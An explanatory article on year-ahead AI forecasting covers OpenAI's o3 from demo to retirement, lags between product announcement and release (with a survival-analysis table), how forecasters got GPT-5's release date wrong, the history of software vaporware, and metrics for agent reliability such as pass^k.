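# Forecasting AI one year ahead: product releases, reliability and the grading of predictions

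## What does a one-year forecast about AI predict?

Forecasting AI one year ahead means making checkable predictions about what AI systems will be able to do in twelve months, which products companies will have released by then, and how much people will rely on them. A forecast may be about a test score, a launch date or a company's revenue. Researchers, companies, journalists and amateurs publish such forecasts, many around the turn of the year.

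Most of these forecasts are about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. The model is the trained program, and a product such as ChatGPT is a service that gives people access to one or more models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sells access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests directly to a model. A model and the products that use it can be released months apart.

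A prediction such as "AI will be able to book travel by next December" is ambiguous because a new ability reaches the public in stages. In a demonstration, the maker shows the system working under conditions it chose. An announcement, which often accompanies the demonstration, is a company's public statement that a system or product exists or is coming. A limited release gives access to selected users, certain regions or paying tiers. General availability means that anyone in the product's intended market can use it. Reliable use means that the system does its task often and predictably enough for users to depend on it, which a company can't establish just by declaring it. Wide use means that a large share of the people or firms who could use the system do. The last few stages need not come in this order, since millions of people may use a product before it is reliable, or it may become reliable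 while only a few hundred testers have access.

### OpenAI's o3, from first showing to shutdown

OpenAI will shut down its model o3 just under two years after first showing it, and most of the stages in that period have exact dates. o3 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and tends to do better when it spends more computing power on them.

OpenAI first showed o3 on 20 December 2024. The evidence of its ability consisted of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of them, ARC-AGI, contains puzzles that most people find easy but that language models had found very hard. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples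 per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI chose those two settings. With 1,024 samples, each puzzle cost an estimated $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person to solve it.

Nobody in the audience could try the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who was live-blogging the event, inferred this from the title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and was a little disappointed. In posts that day, which appear in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024), OpenAI attributed the results to "an early version" of o3 and promised deployment "early next year". Safety researchers could apply for access until 10 January, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. OpenAI warned on the application form, VentureBeat reported, that even they would wait several weeks for o3.

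Anyone forecasting "the release of o3" would have had trouble with the events that followed the demonstration. On 31 January 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini to ChatGPT's Team, Pro and Plus subscribers and to free users. Two days later it launched deep research, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools) that searches the web and writes reports. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes it as running on "a version of the upcoming OpenAI o3 model", so Pro subscribers were using some form of o3 ten weeks before o3 itself came out. On 12 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces that the company would no longer ship o3 as a standalone model and would include it in GPT-5 instead. On 4 April Altman reversed this, announcing a "change of plans" in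 another post that Willison reproduces. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 117 days after the demonstration. In February a careful forecaster would have lowered the probability of a standalone release, and in April raised it again, both times because of news about the company's plans rather than the model's capabilities.

Even the April date marks only a partial release. OpenAI (2025) announced that o3 was available that day to developers and to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, and that business and education customers would get it a week later. Users on the free plan got a smaller model, o4-mini. For developers this was close to general availability, although some had to verify their organisation first. Within ChatGPT it was a limited release, and more than a year later o3 was still available only to paying users.

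### Was the released model the one OpenAI had shown?

The o3 that OpenAI released in April was not the model it had previewed in December. OpenAI's page of highlights from the December event lists the item as "o3 preview", which leaves room for a different final version, and the April launch page does not mention the December model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, reports that OpenAI confirmed the two models were different. The public o3 could take in images, while the preview had handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use, but had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, as it had the preview. It also did not offer customers as much computing power as the preview had used.

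The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI at its low setting and 53% at medium. The preview had scored 76% and 88%, but its settings were not directly comparable. The released model's high setting is the natural comparison for the preview's expensive December run, but at that setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. The tests cannot show how much of the drop came from less computing power and how much from different training.

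Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December OpenAI had claimed a score above 25%. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, got about 10% from the public version. OpenAI's published results had included a lower figure that agreed with Epoch's; the higher one came from what its research chief, Mark Chen, called "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's Wenda Zhou explained that the company had optimised the production model for speed and "real-world use cases". So the scores were lower partly because the product had to be affordable to run. Still, the December numbers were far too high as a forecast of what subscribers would have in spring.

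The best early evidence on reliable use is the system card, a safety and testing report that OpenAI (2025) published on the day of the release. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, OpenAI found that o3 gave more correct answers than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) but also invented facts about twice as often (33% against 16%), because it made more claims altogether. The card also summarises work by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided. METR put o3's 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that o3 completed half the tasks that take a skilled person that long, a success rate few people would call dependable. In June 2025 OpenAI began selling greater reliability as an addition to the ability o3 already had. It released o3-pro, which reasons for longer, and advertised it with a "4/4 reliability" test that counts a question as solved only if the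 model gets it right on all four attempts.

Wide use is harder to judge. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI listed o3 among older models "with limited usage" that it would withdraw from ChatGPT. *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today* (Park, 2026) reports that it did so on 26 August, and OpenAI's schedule of retirements ends API access on 11 December 2026. But several successors had already displaced o3 when OpenAI described its usage as limited, so the description is weak evidence about its use in 2025. The technique behind o3 did spread. A review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), describes reasoning as a signature feature of models from nearly every major lab. Forecasting that most people will use o3 is therefore different from forecasting that they will use a model that reasons as o3 does, and the difference could decide a large bet.

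### Fast at one stage, slow at another

The o3 system card supports two opposite accounts of the same few months. METR found o3's abilities ahead of its projections from earlier trends, but the rate of invented facts about people doubled. Someone who followed only METR's time horizon would have said that AI was moving very fast, even though someone who wanted a trustworthy reference on people might have said that it had gone backwards.

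In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that models become more impressive about as quickly as people with short timelines expect, but their usefulness grows only as quickly as people with long timelines expect. (A timeline is an estimate of when AI will match people at nearly all work.) Dwarkesh thinks it is an excuse to explain this gap by saying that firms take years to adopt any technology. Firms hire new people all the time, and an AI that could learn a job as a person does would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one the firm had already vetted. If firms are not doing this outside programming, he argues, the models must lack something, chiefly the ability to learn on the job. He gives the example of a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is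 really a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model for that. Dwarkesh replies that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for every small judgement in every laboratory, and that human workers are valuable because they do not need one.

Epoch AI offered revenue as a possible counterexample to his contrast. The combined annualised revenue of the leading American labs OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from roughly $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, which suggests that customers found the models useful as well as impressive. However, revenue does not show how many kinds of work the models can take over, and Dwarkesh had already made an exception for coding. Part of the gap between how impressive and how useful the models are may also come from the products built on them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*,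 written in 2026, anticipates that fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools, would make AI significantly more useful than what the public had at the time.

Dwarkesh was writing about the models of late 2025, and opinion has swung since. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes scepticism in 2025, then many experts suddenly predicting very rapid change in early 2026. It says AI has been getting "a bit more useful every month" throughout. Both views can be based on facts, because "AI moved fast this year" may be true of test scores and spending but false of the number of jobs a firm can safely hand over to AI.

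### The forecaster's basic terms

Suppose someone asked on 21 December 2024 whether ChatGPT's paying subscribers would be able to select o3 by 30 April 2025. A forecaster might give a probability of 70%, meaning that of the many such questions to which they give 70%, about seven in ten should turn out "yes". One outcome can't show whether 70% was right or wrong, so forecasters use scoring rules across many questions.

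To reach a number like that, a forecaster often starts with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a group of similar past cases, called the reference class. Suppose 14 of 20 earlier previews had reached paying customers within about four months. The base rate would then be 70%. Choosing the reference class is difficult, because o3 might have resembled a routine model upgrade or OpenAI's video generator Sora, which took from February to December 2024 to go from preview to release.

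Many questions ask for a quantity or a date instead of a yes or no. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, for example "o3 will come out between 20 January and 30 September 2025". Anyone can capture the true value by making the interval wide enough, so a good interval is as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge allows. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people for the best FrontierMath score that any AI would reach by the end of 2025. The median answer was 40%, so about half of them expected a higher score and half a lower one. A single forecaster can also have a median. Someone whose median for an event is 2031 thinks it is as likely to happen before then as after.

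The same survey shows why a benchmark question must specify the test conditions. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for the unreleased o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) excludes that score because it came from the best of five attempts, and a working programmer has no answer key for picking the best one. On FrontierMath, AI Digest did count o3's reported score of about a quarter as the new record. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the demonstration. They were forecasting the best result any AI system would achieve, whereas a forecast of what a subscriber could get from the released o3 would have had to account for Epoch's 10%.

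### Why a year, and what kinds of forecast there are

A year is short enough for forecasters to remember their reasoning and correct it before the next round, but a lot can happen in AI in that time. Between April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI's main line went from o3 through GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after the date on its API version, so a model named in a one-year forecast may be withdrawn before the forecast can be graded. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) counts five changes in the best model, among three companies, in November 2025 alone, though he admits that his judgment of which was best rests mostly on "vibes". Forecasters' expectations can also change within the year. The Redwood Research author had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but later expected faster progress.

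Year-ahead forecasts come in a few main kinds. Surveys collect many people's answers to the same questions and report the spread. AI Digest ran one from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and o3 was demonstrated partway through. Annual lists give one writer's predictions for the coming year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sorted 25 predictions for 2025 by high, medium and low confidence, and gave medium confidence to the claim that few companies would adopt o3 on a wide scale. Scenarios are dated stories of how events might unfold, often over several years, and their authors may revise the dates later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists one such revision, made in early 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. On prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a running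 estimate of the event's probability.

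## How long do announced AI products take to arrive?

o3 reached paying customers 117 days after OpenAI first showed it. Whether that is slow depends on how long other AI products take, and the waits differ widely, even within one announcement. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could take in and produce speech and images as well as text. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it for text straight away. Two days later Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out that the new speech and image features "were not part of that release".

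OpenAI had planned to give the voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June. On 25 June it postponed this by a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*, and the first testers got it on 30 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Voice Assistant to All Paid ChatGPT Users* (2024) reports that the rollout to all Plus and Team subscribers began on 24 September, 134 days after the demonstration. Image output followed on 25 March 2025, 316 days after the demonstration. A question about when OpenAI would release "GPT-4o" therefore had three defensible answers, spanning more than ten months.

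### Sixteen announcements

The table below covers sixteen announcements from 2023 to 2026. The lag is the number of days from the announcement to open access. Open access begins on the first day that anyone in the maker's home market could start using the product at once, free or at its ordinary price, without an invitation or a waitlist. This is looser than general availability, because it counts products that only paying subscribers can use. The count starts when the maker presents the product, not when an executive first mentions a plan. A plus sign marks a product that had not reached open access when its status was last recorded.

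| Product | Announced | Promised for | Limited release before open access | Open access | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 Mar 2023 | same day | none | 14 Mar 2023, paying tiers | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 6 Dec 2023 | early 2024 | testers | 8 Feb 2024, paying tier | 64 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 Feb 2024 | no date | testers | 9 Dec 2024, paying tiers | 298 |
| GPT-4o, text (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | same day | none | 13 May 2024, paying tiers | 0 |
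| GPT-4o, voice (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | late June 2024, for testers | 30 Jul 2024 | 24 Sep 2024, paying tiers | 134 |
| GPT-4o, images (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | no date | none | 25 Mar 2025, paying tiers | 316 |
| Personalised Siri (Apple) | 10 Jun 2024 | 2024 | 14 Sep 2026, waitlist | not by 15 Sep 2026 | 827+ |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 20 Dec 2024 | early 2025 | safety testers | 31 Jan 2025, general | 42 |
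| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 Dec 2024 | early 2025 | safety testers | 16 Apr 2025, paying tiers | 117 |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 Feb 2025 | same day | none | 2 Feb 2025, dearest tier | 0 |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | 26 Feb 2025 | no date for full release | Mar 2025 | 4 Feb 2026, general in the US | 343 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | same day | none | 16 Apr 2025, general | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 Jul 2025 | same day | none | 17 Jul 2025, dearest tier first | 0 |
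| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | same day | none | 7 Aug 2025, general | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | same day | none | 11 Dec 2025, paying tiers | 0 |
| Siri AI (Apple) | 8 Jun 2026 | later in 2026, with iOS 27 | 14 Sep 2026, waitlist | not by 15 Sep 2026 | 99+ |

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, appears twice because the table counts announcements, not products. According to TechRadar's *Siri will officially become Apple’s biggest-ever embarrassment* (2026), Apple first announced a personalised version in June 2024 and said it would launch that year as part of iOS 18, the iPhone's operating system. In February 2026 Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that Apple had been aiming for a March update, but that problems in testing might delay some features until May or September. On 8 June Apple presented what it called "an entirely new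 version of Siri", named Siri AI.

The beta came out on 14 September. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) reports that it can use personal context, recognize what is on the screen and act inside apps, all of which Apple had first shown in 2024. A day later, MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) explained that users had to join a waitlist and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer to get the new Siri. The table defines that as a limited release, so neither Siri announcement had led to open access by then. A more lenient judge would count 14 September, since anyone with a recent enough iPhone could join the waitlist.

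Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt voice assistant, also spent a long time in limited release. Amazon (2025) introduced it on 26 February 2025. From March, Americans could try it by joining a waitlist or buying one of the newer devices, according to ChatAI's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ Nationwide in the U.S. With $19.99 Monthly Pricing* (2026). It opened to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). A February 2025 forecast that "Alexa+ will be out within three months" would have been correct only if "out" included limited release.

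The lags are longer for users in other countries. OpenAI launched its Sora video generator everywhere ChatGPT was available except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (*Sora is here*, 2024). Users in the UK and the EU got it later, and Altman attributed the delay partly to European AI rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU*. Alexa+ reached Japan on 29 October 2026, 610 days after its announcement, and only in an Early Access programme. Amazon (2026) plans to add more than ten further countries in 2027. On the day it announced Siri AI, Apple said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with iOS 27, although Macs would (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, 2026).

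Companies can also withdraw products they have released. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026, less than seventeen months after releasing it. Anyone forecasting in mid-2025 whether people would be able to use Sora a year later would have needed to consider the chance that it would close, which a table of lags between announcement and release doesn't cover.

### A long wait is not always a missed date

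Slippage is the time between the date a company promised and the date it delivered. A product can have a very long lag and no slippage. Sora took almost ten months to reach subscribers, but it had no slippage because OpenAI had not given a date when it previewed the model. Amazon took eleven months with Alexa+ and had not promised a date either.

Of the nine products in the table that were not released on the day they were announced, six had some kind of date attached. Gemini Ultra and o3-mini arrived when Google and OpenAI had promised. Siri AI also arrived with iOS 27 as Apple had promised, if access through a waitlist counts as a release. Whether o3 was on time is arguable, because OpenAI promised it "early next year" and released it in mid-April. The voice mode reached its first testers about a month late. The personalised Siri missed its end-of-2024 date by more than twenty months.

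Two of these promises clearly failed, but most of the companies that kept theirs had chosen wide targets. When OpenAI postponed the voice mode, it moved the full rollout to "this fall" and added that "exact timelines depend on meeting our high safety and reliability bar", according to the statement reproduced by Digital Trends. The rollout began on the third day of autumn. A forecaster who treats "this fall" as a date in September will record far more slippage than one who allows the company until December.

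Measuring from a second announcement can also hide a product's delay. Apple delivered the new Siri on time by the promise it made in June 2026, but it was one of the most delayed products in consumer AI when measured against the original announcement in June 2024. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2026 could use both Apple's poor record with this product and the fact that it had just tied the product to an operating system it releases every September.

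### Counting products that have not arrived

Nine of the sixteen products (56%) arrived within three months. Seven had no lag, and o3-mini and Gemini Ultra took 42 and 64 days.

The table doesn't show whether Siri AI reached open access within six months (183 days), because its record stops at day 99. Leaving it out gives 11 of 15, or 73%, but ignores the fact that it had not arrived in its first 99 days. Routinely leaving out such products makes arrivals look faster than they are, since the slow products are the ones still missing. Counting Siri AI as a failure gives 11 of 16, or 69%, which errs in the other direction because it may have arrived between days 100 and 183.

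Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958, for medical studies in which some patients leave before the researchers know how long they survive. Each case counts only for as long as someone was tracking it. For each day when a product arrives, the calculation finds what fraction of the products pending just before that day did not arrive, and multiplies the running estimate of the share still pending by that fraction.

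| Day | Waiting just before | Arrivals | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 7 | 9/16 = 56.3% |
| 42 | 9 | 1 | 56.3% × 8/9 = 50.0% |
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 50.0% × 7/8 = 43.8% |
| 99 | 7 | 0 (the record for Siri AI ends) | 43.8% |
| 117 | 6 | 1 | 43.8% × 5/6 = 36.5% |
| 134 | 5 | 1 | 36.5% × 4/5 = 29.2% |
| 298 | 4 | 1 | 29.2% × 3/4 = 21.9% |
| 316 | 3 | 1 | 21.9% × 2/3 = 14.6% |
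| 343 | 2 | 1 | 14.6% × 1/2 = 7.3% |

The estimated share of products that arrive within six months is 100% minus 29.2%, or about 71%, which lies between the two crude answers. Within twelve months it is about 93%. Siri AI counts as still waiting until day 99, then drops out of the calculation, so each remaining product counts slightly more.

The method assumes that cases that drop out would have continued much like those that remain. This is doubtful for Siri AI because Apple had already opened a waitlist, so open access was probably closer than for a typical product on day 99. The true six-month share is therefore probably a little higher than 71%. Under the lenient rule, which counts 14 September as the arrival date for both Siri announcements, the shares are 75% at six months and 94% at twelve.

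If a company cancels a product for good, the forecaster should count it as never arriving rather than exclude it. But cancellations aren't always final. OpenAI, for example, reversed its decision to drop the standalone o3.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

People asked to name delayed AI products would probably think of Siri, Alexa+, Sora and the GPT-4o voice mode. Using only those four as a reference class would lead to pessimistic forecasts of when announced products will arrive.

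| Cases | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 56% | 71% | 93% |
| The nine not released on the day | 22% | 48% | 87% |
| The four famous delays | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The four became famous because they were late, so including them can bias the result toward long delays. Releases that arrive on the day they are announced, as GPT-5.2 did, rarely get articles about their timing. Adding more of these releases can just as easily bias the result in the other direction. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1, 5.3 and 5.4 in the months around GPT-5.2. If each reached customers on the day it was announced, adding them would raise the three-month share from 56% to 63%, and adding every small update from every lab would bring it close to 100%.

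A forecaster usually needs the middle row. It only makes sense to ask when an announced product will arrive if it isn't out yet, so same-day releases don't belong in the comparison. A forecaster who applied the 56% to a product that its maker had just demonstrated but not released would be more than twice as confident as the nine relevant cases justify.

The starting date can be disputed. GPT-5 has a lag of zero in the table because OpenAI presented and released it on the same day. But Altman had posted in February 2025 that it was coming, and the lag is 176 days if counted from that post. Using the earlier date would lower the share of products in the table that arrived within three months to 50%.

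Sixteen cases are too few for precise estimates. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 56% would run from about 33% to 77%. For the two out of nine it would run from 6% to 55%, which is too wide to rule out most reasonable estimates. The sample is also not random. Twelve of the sixteen cases come from OpenAI, including three from one event in May 2024 and two from another that December, so one company's habits heavily influence the results. Seven of OpenAI's twelve were same-day releases, and none of the other four were. This may reflect a real difference between a lab that can switch on a model for its subscribers and companies that must fit an assistant into phones and speakers, but four cases are too few to tell. The twelve-month figures are weaker still, because only two products were left by the time of the last arrival, so that arrival alone halved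 the estimated share still to come.

### What forecasters expected of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on the day it announced it, but people had been forecasting the release date for more than two years. Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probabilities without staking money, opened questions about it on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". The odds on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, fell immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) nevertheless inferred from the prices that traders did not expect a very long break.

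Forecasters expected GPT-5 far too early. Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) closed on the last day of 2023 with a median of 25 August 2024, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025. The forecast applied only if an attempted deepfake made major news in 2023, but that condition had little bearing on OpenAI's schedule. Around the same time, Manifold's traders thought it 62% likely that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. OpenAI announced and released it on 7 August 2025, almost a year after the Metaculus median and about six months after the end of the middle half.

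Past release dates gave some reason for doubt. GPT-2 had come 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 another 15 months later, and GPT-4 another 34. A repeat of the last gap would have put GPT-5 at about the end of 2025, which was five months too late, whereas the Metaculus median was nearly twelve months too early. But each gap was also roughly double the one before, and extending that pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 2029. The forecasters may have reasoned that OpenAI had much more money and many more rivals after ChatGPT's success. They correctly expected a shorter gap than the last one but overestimated how much shorter it would be.

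Forecasters twice expected GPT-5 in less than half the time it actually took to arrive. At the end of 2023 the Metaculus median implied a wait of 238 days, and the actual wait was 585. By late September 2024 expectations had moved back, and Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave GPT-5 a 23% chance of arriving before January 2025 and a 62% chance before March. Those prices implied a median wait of four to five months, when more than ten remained.

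The traders went wrong partly because they were forecasting a name. Under Manifold's rules, a model with a different name counted only if OpenAI made it clear that this was the one everybody had been expecting. One trader asked whether o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, counted. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to its Pro subscribers at the end of February 2025. If it had called that model GPT-5, the traders of the previous September would have looked well informed. The market was also a poor measure of how fast AI was improving, because OpenAI released both o1 and o3 while traders were still waiting for GPT-5.

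Forecasts improved as the launch came closer. At one point before the release, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) had a median of 5 July 2025 and an interquartile range of 1 May to 30 September, which included the actual date, 7 August. Its last median was 14 August, a week late. The last median on a separate question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), was 12 August, two days before the forecast announcement date.

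A prediction market's accuracy in the last few weeks before a release is a poor guide to its accuracy a year ahead, partly because some traders may already know the answer in those final weeks. Drew describes a suspicious example in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, bet that the company would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

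### Late software before AI

Software companies were missing release dates long before language models. *Vaporware* (1995) quotes a 1991 computer dictionary that defines vaporware as "promised software that misses its announced release date", usually by a considerable time. By 1995 the word had come up in an American federal court, where opponents of a settlement between Microsoft and the Justice Department wanted a court-ordered investigation into claims that Microsoft made misleading product announcements to gain market power.

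In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao compared the promised and actual release dates of 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995 that companies had announced before introducing them. Of these products, 47% came more than three months late. This figure measures slippage, so it can't be compared with the 56% from the AI table, which measures lag. It is also probably too low for all announced software, because the sample leaves out products that never appeared. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, the Standish Group, a research firm, found that companies had cancelled more than 30% before completion, though the survey wasn't limited to products announced to the public.

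Some of this lateness may be deliberate. Bayus and his colleagues used a model and their data to argue that some firms announce products too early on purpose to keep competitors out of a market. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models a similar case, in which an established firm and a possible rival each have private information about whether a new product would sell, and the established firm may make a false announcement to discourage the rival. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, show that even if everyone knows firms do this, announcements can still carry some information about a product's quality when a firm has a reputation to protect.

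A firm that bluffs about a release date also risks losing market value. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that had missed a product's introduction date and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. None of this research shows that any company in the AI table was bluffing. Outsiders can't tell from Apple's two years with Siri whether Apple meant to hold off competitors or believed its own schedule.

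People also miss deadlines they sincerely expect to meet. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the habit of expecting a task to go as planned even when similar tasks have usually run over. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it by asking 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

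In a further experiment, the students' optimism disappeared when the researchers made them connect their past experience with the task at hand. Experience alone didn't remove it, because students tended to explain away each earlier delay as bad luck that wouldn't recur. Writing a thesis is very different from developing a voice assistant, but if product teams reason the same way, a company's own date is best read as the date the product will arrive if nothing goes wrong.

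The same researchers found that people who predicted when *someone else* would finish made the opposite error and overestimated how long the task would take. The GPT-5 forecasts don't fit this pattern well. Nearly everyone on Metaculus and Manifold was an outsider to OpenAI and could easily look up the earlier release dates, but in 2023 and 2024 they still expected the model much too soon.

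## Why do systems that can do a task often fail to do it reliably?

OpenAI announced and released ChatGPT agent, which carries out errands on the web, on the same day in July 2025, so its delay is zero in the table of sixteen announcements. But subscribers who wanted it to book the same train every Monday still had to find out how often the booking would go wrong.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

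Benchmark scores usually don't show how reliably a system does each task, because they average over many tasks and testers often run each task only once. Suppose two agents both average 80%. Agent A has an 80% chance of completing any task each time it tries. Agent B completes the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest.

Running an agent on the same task several times shows both whether it can do the task and how reliably it does it. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k tries, while pass^k is the share that it completes on all k tries. If the agent completes a task with probability p each time, that task contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

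| Agent | Average score | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| B: always completes 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k makes sense when someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices needs something closer to pass^k, because a wrong payment does harm even if the other three are correct. OpenAI advertised o3-pro with a "4/4 reliability" test, which was pass^4. Agent B would also be easier to employ, because a trial would show which tasks it fails and the company could give those to a person, whereas agent A might get any invoice wrong.

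Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50% and its pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task, was about 35%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^4 of only 6%.

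### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Cutting the error rate to one step in a thousand raises that to about 90%. This would explain why an agent can look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still be too unreliable for an afternoon's work. Consistent with this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

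The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that every error is fatal, and neither is quite true. People correct most of their mistakes, and agents can do the same. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten of its errors has an uncaught error rate of 0.1%, so it would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time. The length of the task then matters much less than whether the agent notices its errors.

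Agents are good at noticing some failures. When researchers at Princeton University made an agent's tools time out or return errors, most agents recovered with little loss. But a misunderstood request doesn't produce an error message, as a broken tool usually does. The same researchers found that rewording a question could lead an agent to run a completely different series of web searches. Each later step built on the misreading, so in this case the dependence between steps made things worse.

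### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton group's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve metrics to measure reliability separately from average success. The metrics fall under four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
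|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether the runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
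| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompts | How much it keeps when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right |
| | Brier | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
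| | Harm | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

Outcome consistency for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over many runs, agent A from the earlier example would score 0.36 and agent B would score 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the researchers wanted metrics that don't rise automatically with accuracy. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

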